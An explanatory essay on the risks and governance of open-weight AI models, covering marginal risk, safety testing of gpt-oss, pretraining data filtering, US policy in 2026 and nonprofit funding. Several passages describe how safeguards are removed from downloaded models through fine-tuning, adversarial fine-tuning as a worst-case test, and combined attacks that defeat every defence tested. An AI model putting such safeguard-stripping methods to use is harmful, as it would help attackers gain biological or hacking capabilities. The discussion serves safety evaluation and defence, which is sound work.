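Possible misuse is a poor reason to withhold a model, because people can also misuse search engines and textbooks. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the idea influential in 2024 with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

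The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding security holes, and amateur criminals would use it to break into 60 small businesses a month. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Break-ins without the release | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 20 a month | 40 more a month |
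| The best open-weight model already available | 50 a month | 10 more a month |
| The same, but a rival will publish an equally good model in four months | 50 a month, then 60 | 10 more a month for four months, or 40 in total |

All three answers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding about one model should probably use the second or third baseline, because these isolate the effect of its own choice. But if five companies all do this and in turn publish models that each add 10 break-ins a month, the total doubles from 50 to 100, even though each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. A government setting rules for the whole industry therefore needs a baseline that does not change with each release.

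Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits. If small businesses used the same model to find and fix their security holes, and this prevented 15 break-ins a month, the release would make them safer overall.

Reports of real attacks rarely establish what the attacker could have done without an open model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because nobody has shown that the attacker would have failed with a different tool.

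### OpenAI's changing policy on publication

OpenAI has changed its position on openness more than once. In the December 2015 announcement, the founders encouraged staff to publish. Less than a month later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing was a good strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published these emails in March 2024, after Musk first sued it.

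Sutskever was responding to an article about what might happen if AI suddenly became very powerful. He worried that publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous group with a lot of computing power build an unsafe system. Since OpenAI had no investors at the time, the emails are decent evidence that its later secrecy was not purely commercial. They also make its public statements look less candid, because OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that sharing its research was central to its mission.

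OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already published their own replication.

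A staged release gives people time to look for misuse of a weaker model before a stronger one is released. It works only if nobody else publishes an equivalent first, and the last stage is as irreversible as releasing everything on the first day. GPT-2 was a fairly easy test of this approach because it was too weak to do much damage.

OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as an online service. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI stopped disclosing even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety.

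OpenAI returned to open weights on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models under the Apache 2.0 licence, but did not publish the training data. Altman had postponed the release the month before to allow more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back afterwards.

The most important of these tests asked how dangerous the larger model could become in the wrong hands. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method. The team took the part of a well-funded attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then compared the result with other models:

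- Against OpenAI's closed model o3, it did worse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" risk threshold in both areas.
- Against existing open-weight models, it may have been slightly better at biology, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

This is a much better test than asking the released version dangerous questions and counting refusals, because an attacker will modify the model first. The second comparison measures marginal risk. The first, with o3, is a less useful measure because o3 ran behind OpenAI's monitoring and a downloaded model does not, so an open model can add more risk than a stronger closed one.

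The test also shows only what a skilled team could do with the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better fine-tuning methods exist. It covered only two kinds of danger, both of which OpenAI thought of in advance.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A downloaded model has only the protections that its developer built into the weights. Most developers add these late, by training a nearly finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the underlying knowledge, so further training can make it accessible again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that people could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights.

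The team, from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to stop the model from learning biology relevant to bioweapons in the first place. To avoid handling real hazards, they measured "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that experts consider related to the danger but harmless in themselves.

They filtered the training text in two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small AI model trained on examples labelled by experts then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. This second stage separates, for example, a paper on altering a virus from a news story that mentions one. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training,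 and took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and the same design as one of EleutherAI's Pythia models. One trained on the unfiltered text. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second filtering stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. Another version used both stages for the last part of training and so kept more of the harmless science.

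It is hard to test what a model does not know, because a model can beat chance on a multiple-choice exam without knowing the subject. On the standard exam for this kind of biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version of the exam in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests unrelated to biology.

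More importantly, the filtered models still resisted learning the kind of text that had been filtered out after the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

The filtered models also did not regain the missing knowledge when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, the main rival protection. A company that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

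### What filtering does not prevent

Filtering failed as a safeguard when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, they gave each model a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Many people now connect models to search tools that fetch documents automatically, and these tools could supply the same information.

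O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, the model probably adds little marginal risk, because a person could use the same tool without it. This argument is convincing when the hard part is finding a fact, but less convincing when the hard part is understanding ten technical papers and working out why an experiment failed, since a capable model could help a novice with that. The team's models were too weak to test this.

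Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, helped when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, and found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes makes models easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or obedience does not depend on any particular fact. This explanation fits Engels and Nanda's later experiments on Olmo, in which deleting prompts often failed to remove a behaviour.

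If the explanation is right, filtering will probably help less with hacking than with biology. Much of a model's hacking ability is general programming skill, which its developer wants it to have and which comes from an enormous amount of ordinary code.

The researchers also acknowledge that their models were small, handled only text and had no chat training. An attacker who can run 100 steps of further training can probably run many thousands, so 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think good training material would be a bigger obstacle, because the dataset and exam they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to produce.

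The method also conflicts with complete openness. EleutherAI normally publishes its data so that others can study it, but here the team withheld its dataset of filtered text "in an abundance of caution". OpenAI and several other companies also say they filter dangerous material from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked, so outsiders could not tell how much protection it added.

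Progress since then has been hard to see in the models people download. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, Amodei described Anthropic's joint research with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as potentially promising for open models. Related work aims to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a network, which a developer could remove before release. Its advantage over filtering would be that the developer could keep the complete version for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

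Congressional committees wrote in November that anyone could strip the safeguards from the latest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Hedlin wants the United States to develop protections that are hard to remove and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The proposal makes sense partly because so many of the best open models are Chinese, but it depends on someone finding protections that work.

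### A lag of about four months

According to the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's open-source report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the closed ones on average. That leaves little time to decide which capabilities to release.

Mozilla made its own estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. For closed models, this maximum length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks roughly 1.74 times as long as open models can.

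Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Progress seems unlikely to follow this projection so neatly, because Mozilla used a simplified version of METR's method and some open models have improved by learning from closed ones, which helps them catch up but not overtake.

An average can also be misleading about a particular danger. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. That same month, the institute and its US counterpart judged Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other leading models. In September, an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. According to the congressional committees, the developer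 of that American model had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Supporters of openness argue that withholding a model achieves little when open models are only a few months behind closed ones. If other people will soon have the same capability, withholding it mostly deprives honest users. Defenders also need tools roughly as good as the attackers', and when the lag is small they can get them without depending on two or three companies.

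People who worry about open release see the same four months as a very short warning. Whatever a closed model can do in January, anyone may be able to do with an open model in May, without monitoring or a reliable way to stop them. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. For instance, if a company finds in January that its closed model can break into a common type of server, it can tell the manufacturer, and the owners have until about May to install the fix.

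The second argument seems stronger for hacking, where a few months is long enough to repair many of the most important systems, though not all. But for biology, nobody can be very confident of developing and distributing a vaccine against an unknown virus in four months, so a brief delay would be nearly useless, and developers would instead have to decide whether to release the capability at all.

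### The case for release and the case against

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose first signatories included Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, sets out the main arguments for openness. Closed models can also fail or leak, and outsiders may be unable to tell. If everything runs on a few closed models, a fault in one affects a huge number of people. With open models, many researchers can look for faults and develop protections, as programmers have long done with open-source software. The letter concedes that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse".

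The Open Source Initiative joined a university-led call for more American open models in September 2026. It argued that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs, and did not rely on the claim that more people can check such models.

There is some evidence that open models help defenders. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a company that used one on its own hardware to respond to an attack. The company said it did "in hours what would usually take days". A closed model might have been just as fast, but the company would have had to send its supplier sensitive data about the attack.

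Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero, also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts. The report recognises that open weights let researchers around the world improve models and fix their flaws, but warns that there is no way to roll back every copy once a model is public. Bengio and others who share this concern ask whether a few capabilities are so dangerous that nobody should release them irreversibly. They can accept, and often welcome, the publication of nearly everything else.

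Amodei makes a similar distinction. In the July post he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

The two sides disagree most about whether to compare open models with software or with biology. The software comparison has the same limit as Mozilla's earlier defence of openness, because scrutiny mainly helps with faults that users want to fix. Scrutiny could reveal a dangerous ability sooner, but it would not remove the model from anyone who had already downloaded it.

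The case for release is strong for most models and weak for a model that gives real help with a mass-casualty weapon. It is hard for a developer to know which kind it has before publishing. Amodei proposes mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for biological, hacking and alignment risks, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. The exemption would suit Ai2 and EleutherAI, whose models are far from the frontier. To be useful for open models, the tests would have to cover versions altered as an attacker might alter them, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

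Amodei's company would benefit from rules that slowed its open competitors, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. Nvidia has an interest too, because it sells chips to people who run open models. These interests are not evidence about whether biological viruses are harder to defend against than computer bugs.

### The American debate of summer 2026

US politicians had argued about restricting open weights before. In July 2024, the Biden White House supported open models in a report and said there was no need to restrict them yet, according to Matt O'Brien (2024) of the Associated Press. A year later, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the new administration wanted American companies to export such models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported.

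The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 restarted the argument. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than comparable models. Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

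The officials' public complaint was mostly about copying. Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a technique called distillation. He defended the common, legitimate use of distillation to make smaller models. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over large-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He also mentioned the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Adding these companies to it would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence.

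OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter on 24 July in response to the threat of restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google also signed it. OpenAI's position was therefore somewhat unclear. It said it supported open models within a "national framework" but did not explain what the framework would require of them.

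Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer from attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is probably the best argument against the ban officials were considering. It applies whether or not open models are dangerous, since a criminal can download the weights from another country. He worried more about an authoritarian government building the most powerful models, and to counter that he wanted tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

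Other critics focused on the economic cost. Brookings, a think tank, compared a ban to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it said had raised prices and reduced innovation at home while Chinese manufacturers gained ground elsewhere. As a compromise, Just Security proposed allowing any model, Chinese or American, to be sold in the United States if it passed safety tests.

The administration backed away in August. Its new framework for testing advanced models before release is voluntary, covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might extend it to open models later. The New York Times found that senior officials had also considered sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business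 with the Chinese developers. After the industry objected, they dropped these ideas for now and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban "and declined it", which is accurate so far but sounds too final. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). However, members of Congress were working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). In November the two House committees called for an American alternative, better tracking of which models companies use, and penalties for illicit copying. On 2 December the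 Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Blacklisting would have been a weak safety measure anyway. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released the model that alarmed the committees, and US government testers called that model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. The list can make it harder for American companies to do business with Zhipu, but it can't remove a released model from the internet.

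The framework lets American companies submit closed models for government review before release, even though they could still correct or withdraw those models afterwards. It exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot released the model. They found it less capable than feared, but if it had been more capable, they could only have warned people.

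## Who governs shared projects and who pays for them

The software around a published AI model keeps changing, and somebody has to decide on the changes. AI agents, for example, need a standard way to connect to calendars, databases and other programs. If one company owns that standard, its rivals have to trust it not to change the standard in its own favour. Companies often address this by handing the project to a vendor-neutral foundation, a nonprofit that holds shared software so that no single company owns it.

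### How a company gives a project away

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 with projects from three companies. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions, and the payments company Block contributed an agent named goose.

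When a company donates a project in this way, it mainly gives up the project's trademarked name, its web addresses, and the online repositories where programmers store the code and discuss changes. The code is usually public already, under an open-source licence, and the people who wrote it normally keep their copyright. The name is probably the most valuable part, because anyone could already copy MCP, but only the owner of the name can decide which version counts as MCP.

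AAIF's governing board controls the budget, recruits members and chooses which projects to accept. Each project's maintainers, the programmers who approve changes to it, make the technical decisions. MCP's lead maintainers came from Anthropic and stayed in charge after the donation, so Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP but at first kept nearly all its influence over how MCP works.

Companies typically get seats on the board of a Linux Foundation project by buying membership, which is sold in tiers. Each top-tier member pays the highest annual fee and appoints a director, while lower-tier members together elect a few. Top-tier membership of the Linux Foundation itself, which is separate from membership of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), has long cost $500,000 a year. AAIF began with eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and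 OpenAI.

The arrangement is designed so that none of the eight can win a vote alone. But six of them sell AI models or cloud computing, so a proposal that helps sellers and hurts their customers would start with a lot of support.

The board gained a member with different interests on 15 September 2026, when the Gates Foundation became the first philanthropic organisation to join AAIF and its adviser Matt Vasey took a seat. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* says the aim is for the technology to reflect the needs of low- and middle-income countries from the start. AAIF's director, Mazin Gilbert, acknowledges that the communities with the most to gain are often far from where people make decisions.

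One vote on a board of large companies can't change much, and it doesn't give a vote to a Kenyan farmer who relies on an AI agent. The Gates Foundation may do more by sponsoring the first MCP developer summit in Africa, in Nairobi, and helping people from across the continent attend. Programmers who go on to contribute code could eventually become maintainers, who have more say than directors over how the technology works.

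### At Apache, only people can be members

The Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that hosts hundreds of open-source projects, does not accept companies as members.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | Apache Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies and other organisations | Individuals, whom existing members elect |
| Board | Top-tier members appoint directors; lower tiers elect some | Members elect every director |
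| What a company gets for its money | Membership and, in the top tier, a board seat | Public thanks as a sponsor, but no vote |
| Technical decisions | Each project's maintainers | Each project's management committee |

The difference is smaller in practice, because many of Apache's contributors work for companies that use the software. Apache expects them to vote as individuals, but they still know what their managers want. The rule matters most when somebody changes jobs. A programmer who leaves Google for a university keeps the vote, and Google loses whatever influence it had through that person. At AAIF, a top-tier member can appoint a replacement.

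Apache launched a Responsible AI Initiative in April 2026. Its charter, quoted in *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far* (Khudairi, 2026), commits it to supporting the open-source technologies behind AI and helping Apache's projects adopt AI responsibly. Its four principles are human oversight, licensing integrity, security and documentation. "Responsible" here mostly describes how Apache's own programmers should work. The principles include no test of whether the AI that other people build with Apache's software benefits anyone.

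The initiative's most concrete result so far is a set of security scans covering 230 repositories from 75 Apache project committees. Apache's teams completed the scans in three days through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the company's advanced models to look for security flaws. Volunteers could hardly have done this by hand, though a completed scan doesn't mean anyone has fixed the flaws it found.

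Apache also relies on a gift that Anthropic could withdraw. Companies donate access to models and tools as well as money, and Apache is drafting guidelines on how projects should govern and use donated funds, computing time and model usage. This seems a sensible precaution because, although sponsors have no vote at Apache, a project that builds its routine checks around one company's model would find it hard to do without that company.

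Apache Sourcelume, another project that supports the charter, is developing open-source tools for recording where AI training data came from. Its work is closer to what Ai2 and the Swiss team mean by trustworthy AI, because the tools would help outsiders check a developer's description of its data.

### What a neutral owner can and cannot do

A neutral owner mainly prevents any one company from restricting a shared project. In 2023 the software company HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud services, from an open-source licence to one that restricted competitors. HashiCorp could do this because it controlled the project. Users copied the last open version and put the copy, OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation, where no single company can make the same change.

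This protection is valuable to a business deciding whether to build on MCP, but it does very little to make using MCP safe. In November 2025, a month before the donation, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent and tools connected through MCP to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect the attack and ban the accounts because the hackers were using its model on its computers. AAIF does not run anyone's agents, so it could not have done either.

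A foundation can still make the standard itself more secure, for example by making it harder to disguise a malicious tool as a harmless one. That helps protect careful users from attackers, but it doesn't protect anyone from a malicious user.

### Nvidia's alliance gets a new host

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with many technology companies, security firms and open-source organisations. The members plan to share open tools for protecting AI systems, including open-weight models and agents. By early September, the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the move in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, because he had found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed such a group.

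The move is a useful test of neutrality because it changed little besides the host. The Linux Foundation had been a partner from the start, and the alliance was already building on two of the foundation's security projects. Nvidia's influence should now shrink if it came from owning the alliance, but Nvidia could keep steering the work if its influence came from supplying most of the engineers, money and computing power.

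Vaughan-Nichols expects other companies to contribute more readily because they would not be joining something Nvidia controls. A rival chipmaker contributing important code, or the alliance choosing a tool over Nvidia's objections, would be good evidence for this. The change of host is not, because the same people led MCP before and after its transfer, and the alliance will probably start the same way. Any real shift would come later, as people from other companies take over parts of the work.

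### Who pays for Ai2

Hosting software is cheap compared with training models, so a nonprofit that trains models depends much more on its funders. Ai2 relied on Paul Allen's money from its founding in 2014. According to GeekWire, its largest supporter is now the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, which Allen left instructions to create. The fund used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget, but it now considers individual proposals.

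With an annual budget, Ai2's managers could start an uncertain project and explain it later. Under the new arrangement, the funder reviews proposals and decides in advance which projects go ahead. A large training run that may fail is harder to justify this way than a tool for cancer researchers. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same". People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the new arrangement contributed to the departure of senior researchers.

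| Ai2's other funders | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $75 million over five years | Open AI models for scientific research |
| Nvidia | About $77 million, including hardware | The same project |
| Google | About $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits | An open climate model |

The first two make up the $152 million award that GeekWire reported in 2025. The public money is less certain than that figure suggests. By June 2026, the National Science Foundation had committed $18.1 million, about a quarter of its expected total, according to its award record for *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*.

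Nvidia is supplying its HGX B300 systems, powerful machines for training models, and benefits if researchers learn to work on its hardware. However, Google has already recreated one Olmo model's training run on its own chips, so full publication seems to limit how far a donor can tie Ai2's work to its products. Ai2 also argues for giving computing power to open projects because other people can reuse the data, checkpoints and methods long after training ends, whereas much of the work behind a closed model never leaves the company.

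Google's grant, announced on 4 November 2026, has a narrower purpose. Ai2 will turn NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). It plans to add the ocean to the model and release the training code. Google Cloud and Ai2 had previously made a joint $20 million commitment to an alliance of cancer centres (Google Cloud, 2025).

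The climate tool may well do more good than another language model. But the cash in this grant is almost twice the $2.75 million that Ai2 estimated for training and evaluating its larger Olmo 3 Think model, and Ai2 has to spend it on improving a model that Google designed. The balance of Ai2's work can change simply because climate and cancer projects attract money more easily, even if no donor tells it to stop working on Olmo.

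### Did Ai2 stop training Olmo from scratch?

When Ali Farhadi left as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that the board had to weigh whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep pace with technology giants. He also said that Olmo would continue and that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded.

At least ten people from Ai2, including Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team, then joined Microsoft's superintelligence group. Microsoft gained much of the expertise behind Ai2's main project without having to donate to Ai2 or sit on its board. The published code and data stayed available to everyone, but most of the knowledge needed to build the next version moved to a company that keeps its most important work closed.

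Nathan Lambert, who had led much of Olmo's later-stage training, also left Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he wrote that after Olmo 3 it was "clear that some changes were coming" and that he never got another large project of this kind started. He described Ai2 as going through a "rebuild" but thought it still had plenty of resources for important research.

In June, people disputed whether Ai2 would still train Olmo from scratch. It would be much cheaper to start with another developer's published weights and train them further, but the resulting model would be fully open only if that developer had also published everything else. If Ai2 started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, nobody outside Alibaba could trace an error back to the original training data.

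Ai2's later releases settle part of the dispute by showing that it has not given up training models from scratch. In October it published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. On 30 November it released five Olmicro models, which it had pretrained itself. But the largest of these has 2.7 billion weights, about a twelfth as many as the larger Olmo 3.

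These releases are better evidence of Ai2's plans than its assurances are. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, told Ai2 in May that open models "remain fundamental", which would be true even if it trained only small ones. Olmo-core 3 suggests that Ai2 wants to train large models again, since it would hardly need such software for Olmicro. Only a new large model could show whether the rebuilt team can match Olmo 3's standing among the models of its day.

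### Mozilla's income from Google and EleutherAI's borrowed computers

Mozilla gets most of its money from Google, which it often criticises. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from the Google deal. By these figures, Google provided roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

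Google pays Mozilla a fee, not a donation, for default placement in its browser. The payment did not stop Mozilla's long campaign against YouTube, which Google owns. But Mozilla, like Google, opposed the US government's proposal to ban Google from paying browser makers for default placement.

Mozilla argued that losing Google's payments would hurt independent browsers and strengthen Google's own browser. That could easily be true, but Mozilla also stood to lose most of its income, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced its argument. In September 2025 the judge let the payments continue but banned exclusive deals.

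EleutherAI has relied more on computing provided by others than on cash. Google's research programme provided the chips for GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model. The cloud company CoreWeave provided them for the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, provided them for Pythia. When EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023, its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva, the cloud company Lambda and the investor Nat Friedman.

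Most of these donors had a commercial reason to want good open models, because they rented out chips, hosted models or built products on them. EleutherAI wanted to publish such models anyway, so they had little to disagree about. The arrangement would be harder to sustain for research concluding that some models should not be open. EleutherAI did some such research in its work on filtering dangerous biology, but with the UK government's AI Security Institute as a partner.

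Relying on several donors also protects EleutherAI if one of them runs short of money, as Stability AI did in 2024. The $100 million offer that EleutherAI's director turned down implies an annual budget of less than about $3.3 million, which is very small for the field.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a funder

The OpenAI Foundation could fund EleutherAI for decades at negligible cost to itself. It has powers over OpenAI's business and also owns part of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), set out in March how it would begin to spend this money.

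| Programme | First priorities |
|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | Alzheimer's; public health data; deadly diseases that attract too little funding |
| AI resilience | Effects on children; defence against biological threats; safer AI models |
| Jobs and economic impact | Practical responses to changes in work, which it was still discussing with experts, unions and businesses |
| Communities | Grants to local organisations that help people understand and use AI |

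Taylor expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. He did not give a deadline for the $25 billion, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year.

The health programme looks promising. Its head, Jacob Trefethen, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Shared medical data is also a good use of charitable money, because companies have little reason to pay for something their competitors can use. In September the OpenAI Foundation published further plans for health data, along with work on AI forecasts for small farmers and on voice technology.

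Not For Private Gain is mainly concerned with the Foundation's oversight of the company, but it also criticises the slow pace of the grants. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be $10 billion on a $200 billion stake. The Foundation plans to pay out $1 billion, or 0.5%. The critics find this especially surprising because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money that helps people prepare is worth much more now than in ten years.

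The 5% rule is a useful benchmark, but the Foundation is not breaking it, because the rule doesn't apply to public charities. Even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out each year's amount. Private foundations also generally cannot keep more than 20% of a company's voting shares, so OpenAI's structure would be difficult to fit under those rules.

Taylor argues that the work "is just beginning" and that $1 billion is a minimum for a period of rapid growth. This is reasonable for the first year. The Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year with roughly 2,000 staff, while the OpenAI Foundation was only beginning to hire. If the OpenAI Foundation had tried to give away $10 billion immediately, it would probably have wasted a good deal of the money. But the argument gets weaker every year, and the Foundation's slow hiring is partly its own choice.

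The Foundation's wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, so it may have to sell some to pay for larger grants. But those shares help protect its control of the company. Selling 5% of them would reduce a 26% stake to 24.7%, which is a small loss in one year but a significant one if repeated for ten. Someone who cares mainly about the Foundation's oversight of OpenAI therefore has a reason to prefer that it give more slowly, or at least fund grants by borrowing or using dividends where it can.

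What the Foundation pays for matters as much as the amount. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed as companies. Not For Private Gain argues that if OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid OpenAI's share, the Foundation's grant added nothing for the public and only saved the business money. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the business would have paid, but the concern is fair, especially because the business gets much of the good publicity.

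### How gifts affect independence

AI companies also give to nonprofits that have nothing to do with AI research. In *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, Varela describes grants and free staff worth hundreds of millions of dollars, given while many charities struggle with cuts to other funding. Anthropic's Claude Corps, a $150 million programme, offers nonprofits AI-trained fellows, grants and AI tools. In June the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million commitment of its own.

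For a food bank, the main risk is dependence. Suppose a fellow from Claude Corps spends a year rebuilding its record system around Anthropic's model. The food bank may then serve more people, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to interfere with how it does so. But when the free help ends, the food bank will have to pay whatever Anthropic charges or rebuild the system again.

The risk is more serious for nonprofits that study AI companies or try to influence the rules for them. There is decent evidence that such organisations can take the money and still act independently:

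- Mozilla campaigned against YouTube while Google provided most of its income.
- Ai2 publicised Goodfire's discovery that its own training data encouraged harmful answers, although a flattering story would have been easier to sell to donors.
- EleutherAI turned down the $100 million offer in order to keep its charitable status.

The evidence on the other side mostly concerns which work gets done. Ai2 is improving a Google model because Google paid for the work. Apache's security teams use Anthropic's models because Anthropic gave them access. Mozilla defended Google's payments when its own budget was at stake. The Linux Foundation signed Nvidia's letter in favour of open weights a few weeks before it took over Nvidia's alliance, but it has supported open technology for so long that it would surely have signed anyway.

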